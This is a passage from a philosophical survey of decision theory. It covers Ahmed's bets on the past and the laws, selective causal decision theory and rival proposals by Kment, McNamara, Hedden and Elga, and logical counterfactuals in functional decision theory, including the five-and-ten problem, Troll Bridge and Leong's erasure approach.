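| Dorr | the microscopic past | can be the same | different |
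| Gallow | Closure | same | same if the nearby worlds contain miracles, otherwise unclear |
| Intervention on the act | the rule from makeup to act | same | same |

Gallow meant his account to work with either Lewis's or Dorr's nearby worlds, but here the choice matters. In Dorr's worlds, the guarantee makes the act and the prediction match every time, so Gallow's conditions seem to imply that each influences the other. Schwarz raises a similar worry about the valley road. If cars can't vanish in nearby worlds, the conditions allow an equation that makes whether cars entered the road depend on whether they were there later.

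Leong's charge fits Lewis's answer best. In Lewis's account, a small miracle after the scan makes Joe take one box although Omega predicted two, which the laws and the setup together rule out. A two-boxer can reply that the description of a problem covers what actually happens, and need not stay true when we suppose that something else happened. When we ask what would have happened if someone had struck Goodman's match, we don't insist that it still failed to light. Similarly, "Omega is never wrong" may be true of everything people actually do but false of what Joe would have done.

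The reply fails if the problem stipulates that Omega would have been right *whichever* act Joe performed, with "would" in its standard, non-backtracking sense. A point-counterfactual that changes Joe's act but not the prediction then contradicts the problem, and positing a miracle does not remove the contradiction. But a two-boxer who accepts this stipulation has already accepted the disputed claim that Joe would have found the million if he had taken one box. That claim follows from the stipulation whether or not the world is deterministic.

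## Bets on what one is determined to do

A small miracle in Joe's brain doesn't change what is in the boxes, but Arif Ahmed devised several bets whose payoffs do depend on the laws or on what the past determines. He offers them as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the best known, the point rule recommends a bet the agent can see she will lose.

### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy writes a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Suzie must choose between two bets on it.

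| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world yesterday determines that Suzie takes Bet 2. She trusts Billy and is certain of determinism, but she doesn't yet know which bet she will take.

If Suzie takes Bet 2, yesterday's state determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. The other two payoffs in the table can't occur. Ahmed described the case to people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, and all of them preferred Bet 2.

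The point rule recommends Bet 1. Let p be Suzie's credence in P. She can't affect yesterday's state, so p is the same for both bets:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead of Bet 2 for every p, just as two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the agent thinks is in the box. But a bookmaker who kept repeating the offer would collect $1 a round from anyone who followed the advice to take Bet 1. Under the timeless rule, read as a rule about consistent counterfactuals, Suzie should take Bet 2. In a lawful history where she takes Bet 1, the past leads her to take it, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1.

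The argument against the point rule depends on the exact wording of P. Ahmed replaces "yesterday" with a date in the remote past, Christmas Day in 10 million BC, which rules out reading P as a claim about the short transition before the act. He also specifies that P is about what follows from the laws of the *actual* world. P is therefore still true in a world where those laws briefly fail, as long as that world's remote past is one that leads to Bet 2 under the actual laws. Lewis's small miracle happens just before the act, so it does not change whether P is true.

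Ahmed also argues that, in all the alternatives Lewis's account allows, a law must have failed for Bet 1 to win or Bet 2 to lose. Taking Bet 1 is therefore like staking $1 at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes, although Suzie is certain they won't. He compares her to a tennis fan who knows that Federer will win 95 percent of his future matches against Nadal, but also that Nadal will win all those on clay. Just as the fan shouldn't back Federer on clay, Suzie shouldn't choose a bet by how it does across nearby worlds when she knows how it does in the actual one.

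### Three ways to resist the argument

An obvious reply is to cross out the two payoffs that can't occur, which leaves a sure loss for Bet 1 and a sure gain for Bet 2. Ahmed answers that a causal decision theorist isn't entitled to do this. Before choosing, Suzie has some credence in P, and the point rule gives that weight to the $10 she would win by taking Bet 1 if P is true. Ahmed thinks removing this payoff means giving up causal decision theory.

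Someone could instead adopt a broader idea of causation, such as the agency theory, on which an act influences anything that would remain correlated with it even if a free agent controlled the act directly. Suzie's choice of bet then influences the remote past, and causal decision theory recommends Bet 2. But by the same reasoning, every act would influence the past states that determined it, and Ahmed doubts that this relation is still causation. He is willing to let defenders of the theory conclude that everything we do affects the distant past.

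The causal decision theorist can also deny that Suzie is free if determinism is true, and so deny that the theory applies to her. Ahmed responds with a version in which the laws are chancy. Suppose that some past condition Q goes with Bet 2, and its absence with Bet 1, but only 80 percent of the time. The payoffs are now smaller:

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $3 | loses $1 |
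| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $3 |

Under the point rule, Bet 1 is always $2 better than Bet 2. But someone who takes Bet 1 has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so she should expect to lose 20 cents (0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1), while someone who takes Bet 2 should expect to gain 20 cents.

This version is less damaging than the original. Every payoff in the table is possible, and a two-boxer already accepts that an act can be better even if the people who choose it usually do worse. The original is so hard to accept because the $10 prize cannot be won.

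### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed's other well-known bet is on the laws of nature. In McNamara's version, L is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws without exception, and you are almost certain that L is true.

| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against L | $0 | $1 |

You should plainly bet on L, since you think it is almost certainly true and nothing you do can affect it. But suppose you bet on L and win. On Lewis's account, if you had bet against L instead, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and you would still have won. Betting against L would therefore win whenever betting on L would. This means the point rule always permits you to bet against L, and requires you to if you have any credence that L would be false whichever way you bet.

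These bets are a problem for Lewis's account because it lets the laws vary with the act. Dorr's lawful alternatives avoid both problems, since L stays true whichever way you bet, and the remote past can differ when Suzie takes the other bet. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a variant that is also a problem for Dorr's account. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's, but the bets are now on whether the laws of nature, whatever they may be, together with the state that the *actual* world was in yesterday, determine that she takes Bet 2.

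On Dorr's account, the laws would be the same whichever bet Suzie took. The proposition refers to yesterday's actual state, even when we use it to describe a world with a different past. It therefore has the same truth value whichever bet we suppose she takes, Bet 1 dominates again, and she loses $1. So someone who rejects small miracles escapes Ahmed's bets but not others built in the same way.

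### Selective Causal Decision Theory

Sandgren and Williamson exclude the impossible payoffs, which Ahmed said a causal decision theorist could not do. They introduce their theory with the example of Simone, who is certain of determinism. She may bet on H, a proposition about the past to which she gives a credence of 0.99. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. But she has worked out that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet.

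| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | $10,000 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The point rule values accepting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, but the only possible outcome of accepting is that Simone loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson allow that, if H is true, it may be true that she would win the car if she bet. They deny that this is a reason to bet, because she could get the car only in a world with different laws.

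They call their rule Selective Causal Decision Theory. It has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of an act A and a dependency hypothesis K in which A would break a law if K were true.
2. For each act, set aside the hypotheses that step 1 crossed out for it, and rescale the credences in the others so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate each act's expected utility with its own rescaled credences, and choose an act with the highest result. An act with no hypotheses left is not permissible.

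In symbols, the value of an act is:

U(A) = Σ cr(K given that no hypothesis crossed out for A is true) × v(outcome of A in K)

For Simone, step 1 crosses out the car. Accepting then has only one hypothesis left, the one on which H is false, so accepting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. For Suzie, it crosses out the $10 gain and the $10 loss. Bet 1 is worth −$1, Bet 2 is worth $1, and she takes Bet 2. (In Sandgren and Williamson's own version, Bet 2 wins $2.)

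Lewis's rule can ignore a hypothesis only by giving it zero credence, which excludes it for every act. The selective theory can ignore a hypothesis for one act and count it for another, so it can treat Suzie's case differently from Newcomb's problem. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem has a 99 percent record, no combination of act and prediction has to break a law, so the theory excludes none of them and two-boxing still wins by $1,000.

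Most decisions are like this, even for someone who is certain of determinism. She believes that only one of her options wouldn't break a law, but she doesn't know which one, so she has no particular outcome to cross out. Sandgren and Williamson also leave open whether other facts could justify crossing out an outcome. For example, if a time-traveler told you that you won't survive tomorrow's battle, you might ignore the outcomes in which you do.

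The theory can also handle doubts about determinism. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, on which nothing determines Suzie's choice, Bet 1 wins $10, and Bet 2 loses $10. If she gives 60 percent credence to P, 30 percent to the hypothesis that determines Bet 1, and 10 percent to the new one, Bet 1 is worth $1.75 and Bet 2 about −$0.57. If she instead gives 39 percent to the hypothesis that determines Bet 1 and 1 percent to the new one, Bet 1 is worth about −$0.73 and Bet 2 about $0.82. The point rule recommends Bet 1 in both cases.

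Ahmed objected that a theory that excludes payoffs is no longer causal. Suzie may seem to ignore the $10 because taking Bet 1 would be evidence against P, which is how an evidential decision theorist reasons. Sandgren and Williamson reply that she ignores it because of what she believes the laws allow, and that any evidence her act provides is a by-product. Their theory excludes the unlawful outcomes and then compares the rest causally, as Lewis's does.

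It is harder to decide how sure the agent has to be. Suppose Suzie is only 99 percent confident that the past determines her choice in the way Billy described. Sandgren and Williamson consider three standards:

- If she must be *certain* that an outcome would break a law before crossing it out, she keeps all four payoffs and takes Bet 1.
- If high confidence is enough, she may cross out the $10 payoffs and take Bet 2, but then some small drop in confidence will reverse the advice.
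- If she must *know* that the outcome would break a law, the answer depends on whether her belief counts as knowledge.

They don't choose between these and have no firm intuition about the case. They point out that even slight doubt makes winning $10 possible, though unlikely.

### When the predictor cannot err

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the selective theory escapes Ahmed's counterexamples and lets agents deliberate about choices that may be predetermined. But he doubts that it achieves a further aim of recommending two-boxing in *every* version of Newcomb's problem.

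A predictor that can't err shows why this aim is difficult. If the agent is certain that the prediction is right but thinks the laws would allow a mistake, the selective theory excludes no outcomes, and she takes both boxes. But if she is certain of the guarantee described earlier, that the laws and the setup rule out every mistake, then taking one box and finding it empty or taking both and finding the million would break a law. The theory excludes these two outcomes, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, and it recommends taking one box.

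Under the strictest of the three standards, she should take both boxes if she is almost certain that the laws rule out mistakes, but only one if she is fully certain. Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a tiny change in credence can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one. This explains why the advice changes, but it is still strange that so much money should depend on such a small change in credence.

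Ahmed argues that the case for one-boxing extends to ordinary predictors. He treats a 99 percent predictor as a lottery, with a 99 percent chance of a predictor that is certainly right and a 1 percent chance of one that is certainly wrong. Averaging the payoffs in the two cases, weighted by their chances, strongly favors one-boxing. Sandgren and Williamson block this argument by pointing out that "the predictor is right" is not a dependency hypothesis. Since the contents of the box don't depend on the agent's act, whether the predictor was right does depend on it.

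Their reply doesn't deal with a finer division of the possibilities. Suppose an agent is certain that the past determines her choice, but the laws allow the predictor to miss whatever it is that determines it. She starts out undecided, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. If we describe the past in enough detail to include what it determines, there are four possibilities:

| | Full box, past determines one-boxing | Full box, past determines two-boxing | Empty box, past determines two-boxing | Empty box, past determines one-boxing |
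|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 49.5% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | unlawful | unlawful | $0 |
| Two-box | unlawful | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | unlawful |

None of these four facts about the past depends on what she does. If we exclude the unlawful outcomes and rescale the remaining probabilities, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. These are the values evidential decision theory gives, even though the predictor can make mistakes.

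Sandgren and Williamson can reject this table because they define dependency hypotheses to include only what is needed to settle each act's payoff, and the contents of the box already settle that. Their two-box answer therefore relies on a rule about how much detail to include. The rule is natural, since Suzie's payoffs depend on what the past determines, whereas the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend only on what is in the box. But under this rule, an agent who accepts everything in the finer table must still decide not to use it.

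Solomon also states the difficulty more generally. If the past determines that an agent takes two boxes, then her taking one box contradicts that past together with the laws. The contradictory combination has no outcome, so its utility is undefined. But the usual reasoning for two-boxing gives each past the same weight whichever act is being evaluated, so this combination gets some weight. If any part of a sum is undefined, so is the total. Anyone who suspects that the past determines her choice therefore can't calculate the expected utility of either act.

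Solomon sees three ways out, all of them costly:

- The agent can assume, whenever she makes a decision, that nothing has determined it. She may have good evidence that this is false.
- She can give the contradictory combinations no weight. She may then have to give up two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem.
- She can give them a value by asking what *would* happen in a nearby world that breaks the laws. This leads back to Bet 1.

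Sandgren and Williamson take the second approach and avoid most of its drawbacks by keeping their hypotheses coarse. Kment and McNamara also do not rely on impossible outcomes, but they hold different things fixed.

### What McNamara, Kment and Hedden hold fixed

McNamara changes the counterfactuals instead of the rule for choosing. One of his examples comes from Michael Slote, who credits it to Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline a bet on heads while the coin is still spinning, and it lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, even though nothing had yet determined how the coin would land when you declined. But it doesn't seem true that you would have won if somebody had flipped a different coin. McNamara concludes that we hold fixed whatever matters in the context, as long as the supposed event would not have affected it.

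The columns of a decision table are the possible answers to a question, and the decision depends on which question that is. Each column must be unaffected by the agent's act, be compatible with every option, and determine what each option pays. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the contents are held fixed and the agent takes both boxes. In Betting on the Laws, the question is whether L is true, so the truth value of L is held fixed and the agent bets on L.

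Betting on the Past raises two such questions. Suppose Suzie is almost certain of L, and H is a past condition that, together with L, determines Bet 2. The original table asks whether H is true. But this table describes her payoffs equally well:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

She can't hold both answers fixed, because H and L together rule out Bet 1. McNamara therefore says that neither is fixed, and that it is indeterminate what would have happened if she had taken the other bet. When he averages over all the ways to resolve this indeterminacy, the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities, so Bet 2 is worth about $1 and Bet 1 about −$1.

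This gives the right answer in all three cases, and it explains why a two-boxer need not take Bet 1. But it seems to fail where the selective theory does. If the laws and the setup rule out any mistake by the predictor, then "L is true" implies that one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000. Newcomb's problem then also involves a second question because of the laws. By the reasoning McNamara uses for Suzie, the agent should take one box.

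Kment allows less freedom about what to hold fixed. He calls a fact *unaffected* if it isn't a causal result of the agent's decision. The past, the laws, and many facts about the future are unaffected. His principle, Fixity, is that if you are certain that something is an unaffected fact, you should never judge an option by what happens in a world where that fact doesn't hold. He regards reasoning about such worlds as wishful thinking.

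An option's *real value* is how good things are in a world where you take that option and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are. If those facts rule an option out, it has no real value. Kment therefore judges each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it open. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, so when she judges Bet 1, she assumes that the unaffected facts determine that she takes it. On that assumption, P is false and Bet 1 loses $1.

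On this view, the agent should reason like an evidential decision theorist on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and like a causal decision theorist on the assumption that they don't. The value of an option is the average of the two results, weighted by her credence in each assumption given that the option is open.

Kment accepts the implication that, in Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that nothing determines her choice should take both boxes. If she is certain that something does determine it, she should take only one, even if the predictor can make mistakes. He thinks the table with four possible pasts is the right one, because her choice doesn't affect any of those pasts.

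Even a slight suspicion of predetermination can be enough. Take a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, and an agent who starts out undecided and thinks that if nothing determines her choice, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Let w be the weight on the evidential part, which by symmetry is the same for both options. One-boxing then leads by:

979,000w − 1,000(1 − w)

This is positive when w is above 1/980. If d is her credence that something determines her choice, then w = d/(2 − d), so she should take one box when d is more than about 0.2 percent. Few people who have thought about determinism could be about 99.8 percent sure that nothing determines their choices, so in practice Kment's theory is much closer to one-boxing than it first appears.

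His principle also has an odd result for bets on the laws. You have to assert either L or its negation, and you want to say something true. You know that exactly one of the following holds:

- L is true, and determines that you deny it (60 percent).
- L is true, and determines that you assert it (10 percent).
- L is false, and nothing determines what you say (30 percent).

When you evaluate asserting L, you ignore the first possibility, because it rules out asserting L. L is then true with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4. When you evaluate denying L, you ignore the second possibility, and L is false with probability 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. Kment therefore recommends denying L, although you are 70 percent confident that it is true. He thinks this is plausible on reflection. The recommendation follows from refusing to count impossible outcomes, but it shows that an agent who refuses to count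 them can lose more than a few strange prizes.

Brian Hedden's counterfactual decision theory drops the requirement of causal influence. It judges an act by what would probably be the case if the agent performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. Hedden motivates the theory with a bet that McNamara reports. The payoffs are like Suzie's, but the bets are on the proposition that the past and the laws, *whatever they both are*, determine that the agent takes the safe bet. Hedden argues that a causal theory must still recommend the losing bet, because the agent can influence neither the past nor the laws. McNamara doubts that any version of causal theory recommends it, but concedes that some versions may give no advice.

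If we ask only what would be the case, the safe bet is clearly better. In a deterministic world, if Suzie took the other bet, either the past or the laws would be different, and the proposition would be false. But Hedden's theory needs an account of which of the two would differ. If he used Lewis's counterfactuals, the theory would still favor the wrong bet in Ahmed's original case, and if he used Dorr's, it would do so in Kment's variant.

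The table compares the proposals for an agent who is certain of determinism.

| Proposal | What stays fixed | Betting on the Past | Predictor right 99 percent of the time | Predictor whose mistakes the laws rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's rule | the past, until just before the act | Bet 1 | two boxes | two boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson | what settles each act's payoff, leaving out unlawful outcomes | Bet 2 | two boxes | one box |
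| McNamara | the answer to the question that matters in the context | Bet 2 | two boxes | one box, if the laws raise a second question |
| Kment | every fact the decision doesn't affect | Bet 2 | one box | one box |
| Hedden | whatever would be the same if the act were different | depends on the counterfactuals | two boxes, if the prediction would be the same | depends on the counterfactuals |

### Elga's dilemma

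Adam Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, doubts that the two-boxer can treat Suzie's case as special. In a passage McNamara quotes, Elga says Betting on the Past meets the conditions of the dominance argument as fully as Newcomb's problem does, so anyone who accepts that argument for two-boxing is under some pressure to take Bet 1. McNamara replies that two-boxing does better on every acceptable reading of the counterfactuals, while Bet 1 does better only on some.

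Elga also has a more general argument. He claims that no way of supposing an act can give the right answer to a bet on the laws and also recommend two boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs are tied to the same laws. A simple case shows the conflict. Let D be a set of deterministic laws, and let H be a past condition that, together with D, determines that you raise your hand. If H is false, D determines that you lower it. You face two problems:

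- In the first, you raise your hand to bet on D and lower it to bet against D.
- In the second, you raise your hand to take one box and lower it to take two. The opaque box is full if and only if H is true.

To get the bet right, you should stay confident of D, say at 99 percent, whichever act you suppose. If D is true and you raise your hand, H is true, so H is at least 99 percent likely if you raise your hand and at most 1 percent likely if you lower it. The box is then almost certainly full if you take one box and almost certainly empty if you take two, so you should take one.

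You can instead recommend taking two boxes by giving H the same probability, h, under both suppositions. But then, if you raise your hand, the probability that D is true is at most h, because D is true in that case only if H is. If you lower your hand, the probability that D is false is at least h. Betting against D is therefore never worse than betting on it, however confident of D you were initially.

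Melissa Fusco defends causal decision theory against Elga's argument. She treats the laws as a kind of predictor, and points out that an agent's probabilities change as the agent becomes more inclined toward one act. The agent can therefore have different probabilities when betting on the laws than when choosing boxes, whereas Elga assumes that they must be the same. If Fusco is right, the two answers no longer contradict each other. But a change in Suzie's credence can't by itself make Bet 2 the better choice under the point rule, because Bet 1 is ahead by $9 at every value of p.

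### Keeping the prediction fixed

In Elga's second problem, the contents of the box are linked to the agent's act as closely as the laws allow. When facing an ordinary predictor, an agent can ignore impossible outcomes and still hold the prediction fixed.

The agent in the earlier example is certain that something determines her choice, and she faces a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. One-boxing became so valuable in her table because we crossed out the unlawful outcomes and then rescaled the credences in *all* the remaining ones. This raised the probability of a full box from 50 to 99 percent for one-boxing and lowered it to 1 percent for two-boxing. She could instead move the credence in each unlawful outcome to a lawful outcome of the same act with the *same prediction*. Solomon also describes a rule of this kind. She still counts only lawful outcomes, but the box is now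 50 percent likely to be full under both acts, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth the usual $1,000 more.

A similar rule gives Suzie the right answer. No lawful outcome combines Bet 1 with P, so the rule shifts the weight of the $10 prize to the only other case, where P is false. This makes Bet 1 worth −$1, and by the same reasoning Bet 2 is worth $1.

Kment would object that the rule protects the agent's credence about the prediction by changing her credences about what the past determines, which she can't affect either. The two-boxer can answer that every method that leaves out impossible outcomes has to change some credence about the past, and that this rule doesn't change the agent's credence about the prediction, which her payoff depends on. That is a reason to prefer the rule, though not one that Kment has to accept.

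The objection that point-counterfactuals describe impossible worlds therefore doesn't by itself support a timeless-counterfactual. If the laws allow each prediction to occur with each act, a two-boxer can agree that impossible winnings shouldn't count and that Suzie should take Bet 2, and still give yesterday's prediction the same probability for both acts. If the laws don't allow this, no lawful outcome combines taking both boxes with a full opaque box, and the rule against counting impossible winnings recommends taking one box.

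## How to construct a consistent alternative

One-boxers who follow functional decision theory (FDT) also face the objection that they suppose something impossible, and it is harder to answer than the same objection to small miracles. A small miracle breaks a physical law, but we can describe a world that contains one without contradiction. Followers of FDT have to suppose that a mathematical function returns a different result from the one it really returns, and we can't consistently describe a world where that happens.

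Let f be the agent's decision function and x her situation, and suppose that f(x) = a. To evaluate another act, b, she has to suppose that f(x) = b, which writers on LessWrong call a logical counterfactual. This supposition contradicts mathematics, as "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337" does, and anything follows from a contradiction. For example, in Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both. If f(x) is 2 and we suppose that it is 1, then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box holds as much as a full one. An agent who derived everything that follows from supposing each act would find that any act she doesn't perform has every payoff at once.

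Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* describes the two main views of counterfactuals with impossible suppositions. On the first, usually associated with Lewis, all of these counterfactuals are trivially true. On the second, some are true and others false, because they concern *impossible worlds*, which we can represent as collections of sentences that need not be consistent with each other. The second view allows "if f(x) were b, the box would be full" to be true while "if f(x) were b, the moon would be made of green cheese" is false. But an impossible world can contain any sentences, so the agent still needs a rule for which of these worlds to consider.

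### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that hasn't worked out its own choice can wonder whether f(x) is a or b, just as someone who hasn't done a multiplication can wonder about the answer. But if the agent proves things about itself, its reasoning about these options can still go wrong, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it keeps the one it takes. It has access to its own source code. It goes through a list of claims of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", searching for a proof of each in turn. When it finds a proof, it takes the bill with the higher payoff in that claim. The "if" here is the *material conditional*, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is true whenever its first part is false.

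Suppose the first claim on the list is S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If we ignore limits on how long the program can search, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The program finds the proof, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
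4. So if S has a proof, S is true.
5. The program's proof system can establish step 4, because it can reason about the source code. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S does have a proof, and the program takes the $5.

The program has made no logical error. S is true as a pair of material conditionals, because the program takes the $5. But the second half of S is false as a counterfactual, because the program would have got $10 if it had taken the $10. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (Jessica Taylor, 2020) describes the general pattern, in which an agent becomes sure of its act before acting, concludes that anything else would be terrible, and so performs the act it was sure of.

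The result depends on how the program searches for proofs. "If I take the $10, I get $10" can also be proved, and a program that started with the obvious claims would take the $10. Abram Demski, who discussed the problem with Leong in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, therefore treats it as the challenge of designing an agent that takes the $10 through general reasoning rather than a special instruction for this case.

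### Playing chicken with the universe

One solution is to have the program first look for a proof that it won't take the $5 and a proof that it won't take the $10. If it finds a proof for either bill, it immediately takes that bill. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

The new rule ensures that S has no proof, provided the proof system is reliable. Suppose again that S has a proof. The program can also prove from the rules of the game that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. It can't get both exactly $0 and exactly $10, so the two claims together prove that it won't take the $10. The new rule then makes it take the $10, so the system has proved something false, which a reliable system never does. Since S has no proof, the program moves down its list to the obvious claims and takes the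 $10.

The program never has to carry out its threat. An outside observer who trusts the proof system can work out that the program will take the $10, but the program can't prove this itself, so both conditionals remain informative.

Playing chicken fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll will blow up a bridge if the program crosses it and the proof system is inconsistent. The system is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe. But suppose the program could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if it had also proved that it wouldn't cross, or that crossing was worthwhile. Either way the system would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof, so the program doesn't cross. Taylor accepts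 that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that play chicken.

### Replacing the function

Leong's alternative in 2019 was to find a similar function, f′, that really does return b for the input x, and substitute it everywhere that f mattered. In Newcomb's problem, the agent runs f′ and Omega predicts f′. In the twin's game, both players run f′. We then don't have to suppose that f returns b, and every function returns its true result.

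Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to imagining a different decision function therefore fails even for the twins. Leong replaces the function in both rooms, so nothing has to transmit the change from one to the other.

The two methods can't keep every fact, and they differ in which ones they keep. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, I didn't strike a match, the room is dark, and the room is dark only if I didn't strike the match. Each of the last two facts is compatible with my having struck the match, but together they rule it out. Similarly, if we suppose that the agent's function returns b, we can't keep both "her function is f" and "f returns a". FDT keeps the first and gives up the second, which is a truth of mathematics, while Leong does the reverse.

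Kocurek and Jerzak offer some indirect support for Leong's choice. They argue that a supposition against logic makes sense only if some words in it change their meaning. We can't imagine a sentence that is both true and not true if "not" keeps its ordinary meaning, but we can coherently imagine one if its meaning changes. They think the same is true of other impossible suppositions. This suggests that anyone who successfully imagines a decision function f returning b is really imagining that "f" names another function. FDT's defenders could then keep their way of speaking, but they would still have to say which other function they meant.

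Leong requires f′ to have "certain as of yet unstated similarities to f", which leaves open how to construct it. The smallest change is to copy f and add an exception for x. This works in Newcomb's problem, because Omega cares only about which boxes the agent takes. But if someone fined every agent whose program contained a special exception, a two-boxer would count the fine against one-boxing only because we had built the one-boxer by adding an exception.

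We could avoid the exception by imagining an agent who one-boxes for ordinary reasons, perhaps because she grew up differently. But then we need to know what else about her would be different, since she might also be richer or less interested in money. Martín Soto (2023), in *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, notes that replacing one lump of atoms with another is well defined. He says abstraction is what makes the counterfactuals people care about difficult. We can use physics to work out what follows from a new arrangement of atoms in Joe's head, but we need a concept of "Joe, choosing differently" to pick the arrangement.

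### Erasing information in Transparent Newcomb

Leong tried to choose the alternatives by erasing information. An agent sets aside whatever knowledge leaves her with only one possible act, then compares the courses of events consistent with the rest of her knowledge.

He had already argued that an agent's alternatives depend on what she knows. Suppose you and another person must each choose A or B, and you will both choose A. If someone tells you that the other person will choose A, your alternatives are that you both choose A, or that you choose B and they choose A. If someone tells you instead that the other person will choose the same as you, your alternatives are that you both choose A or both choose B. Both statements are true, but only the second makes the other person's choice vary with yours. You could each hear a different statement, so that only one of you treats the choices as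 linked.

Erasure also gives a simple answer to the five-and-ten problem. An agent who knows she always maximizes her money can only take the $10, so she has nothing to compare it with. Leong has her forget that she maximizes and remember only that she takes the $5 with some probability p. Her average payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. Leong sees playing chicken as just a trick that lets a program act as though it had lost some information.

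His main example is Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes. One contains $1,000. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box on seeing that it was full. She sees the million in the box.

The point rule recommends taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. But a perfect predictor would have left the million-dollar box empty for anyone who was going to take both, so taking only that box is the one act consistent with the agent seeing it full. Leong's consistent counterfactuals therefore leave the agent only one option, which makes this a trivial decision problem.

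To get a real comparison, Leong erases the agent's knowledge of what she will do. She must also forget that the box is full, because a full box would reveal her choice. Two alternatives remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. Leong concludes that she should take one box.

This account has a gap, because the predictor has to know what a two-boxer would do on seeing a full box, but no two-boxer can ever see one, since the predictor is perfect. Leong solves this by treating the situation as an input. The predictor gives the agent's program a *representation* of a full box and reads off the response, which works because a program can respond to a description of a situation it could never be in.

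With this device, we can describe each agent by her response to each of the two inputs:

| Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | What she finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes one | takes both | full | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes one | empty | $0 |
| takes both | takes both | empty | $1,000 |

The agent in the third row of the table ends up taking one box and gets nothing, because the predictor considered only her response to a full box. The payoff therefore depends on more than whether the agent ends up taking one box or two, contrary to what Leong wrote.

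Erasing too much causes further trouble. In another of Leong's examples, an agent who takes one box in Transparent Newcomb can then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides, two-boxers end up with either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so two-boxing has no single value. Leong therefore compares complete policies for all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

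Demski objected that forgetting has too many free parameters to simplify the problem much. Someone has to decide what to forget, which seems about as hard as deciding what would have happened. Leong conceded that he had exaggerated slightly in claiming that a rule for erasing information would solve logical counterfactuals "for free". He still thought it would be easier to explain why we care about consistent alternatives than why we care about inconsistent ones.

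Demski also saw less need to avoid the impossible act. In his example, Omega cooks you a dinner that it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. Demski thought you should refuse such meals anyway, because an agent who refuses them never gets them. He liked the motto "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". Leong replied that nobody can make their present situation inconsistent, since they are in it. He thought we should speak of responses to inputs instead. Demski found "input" problematic too, because an agent can predict its act through its own reasoning, without seeing a box or a dinner.

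### Why Leong gave up erasure

In November 2019, ten months after proposing erasure, Leong wrote that thinking in those terms could be "incredibly misleading". He still recommended taking one box in Transparent Newcomb, but he no longer thought that forgetting explained why.

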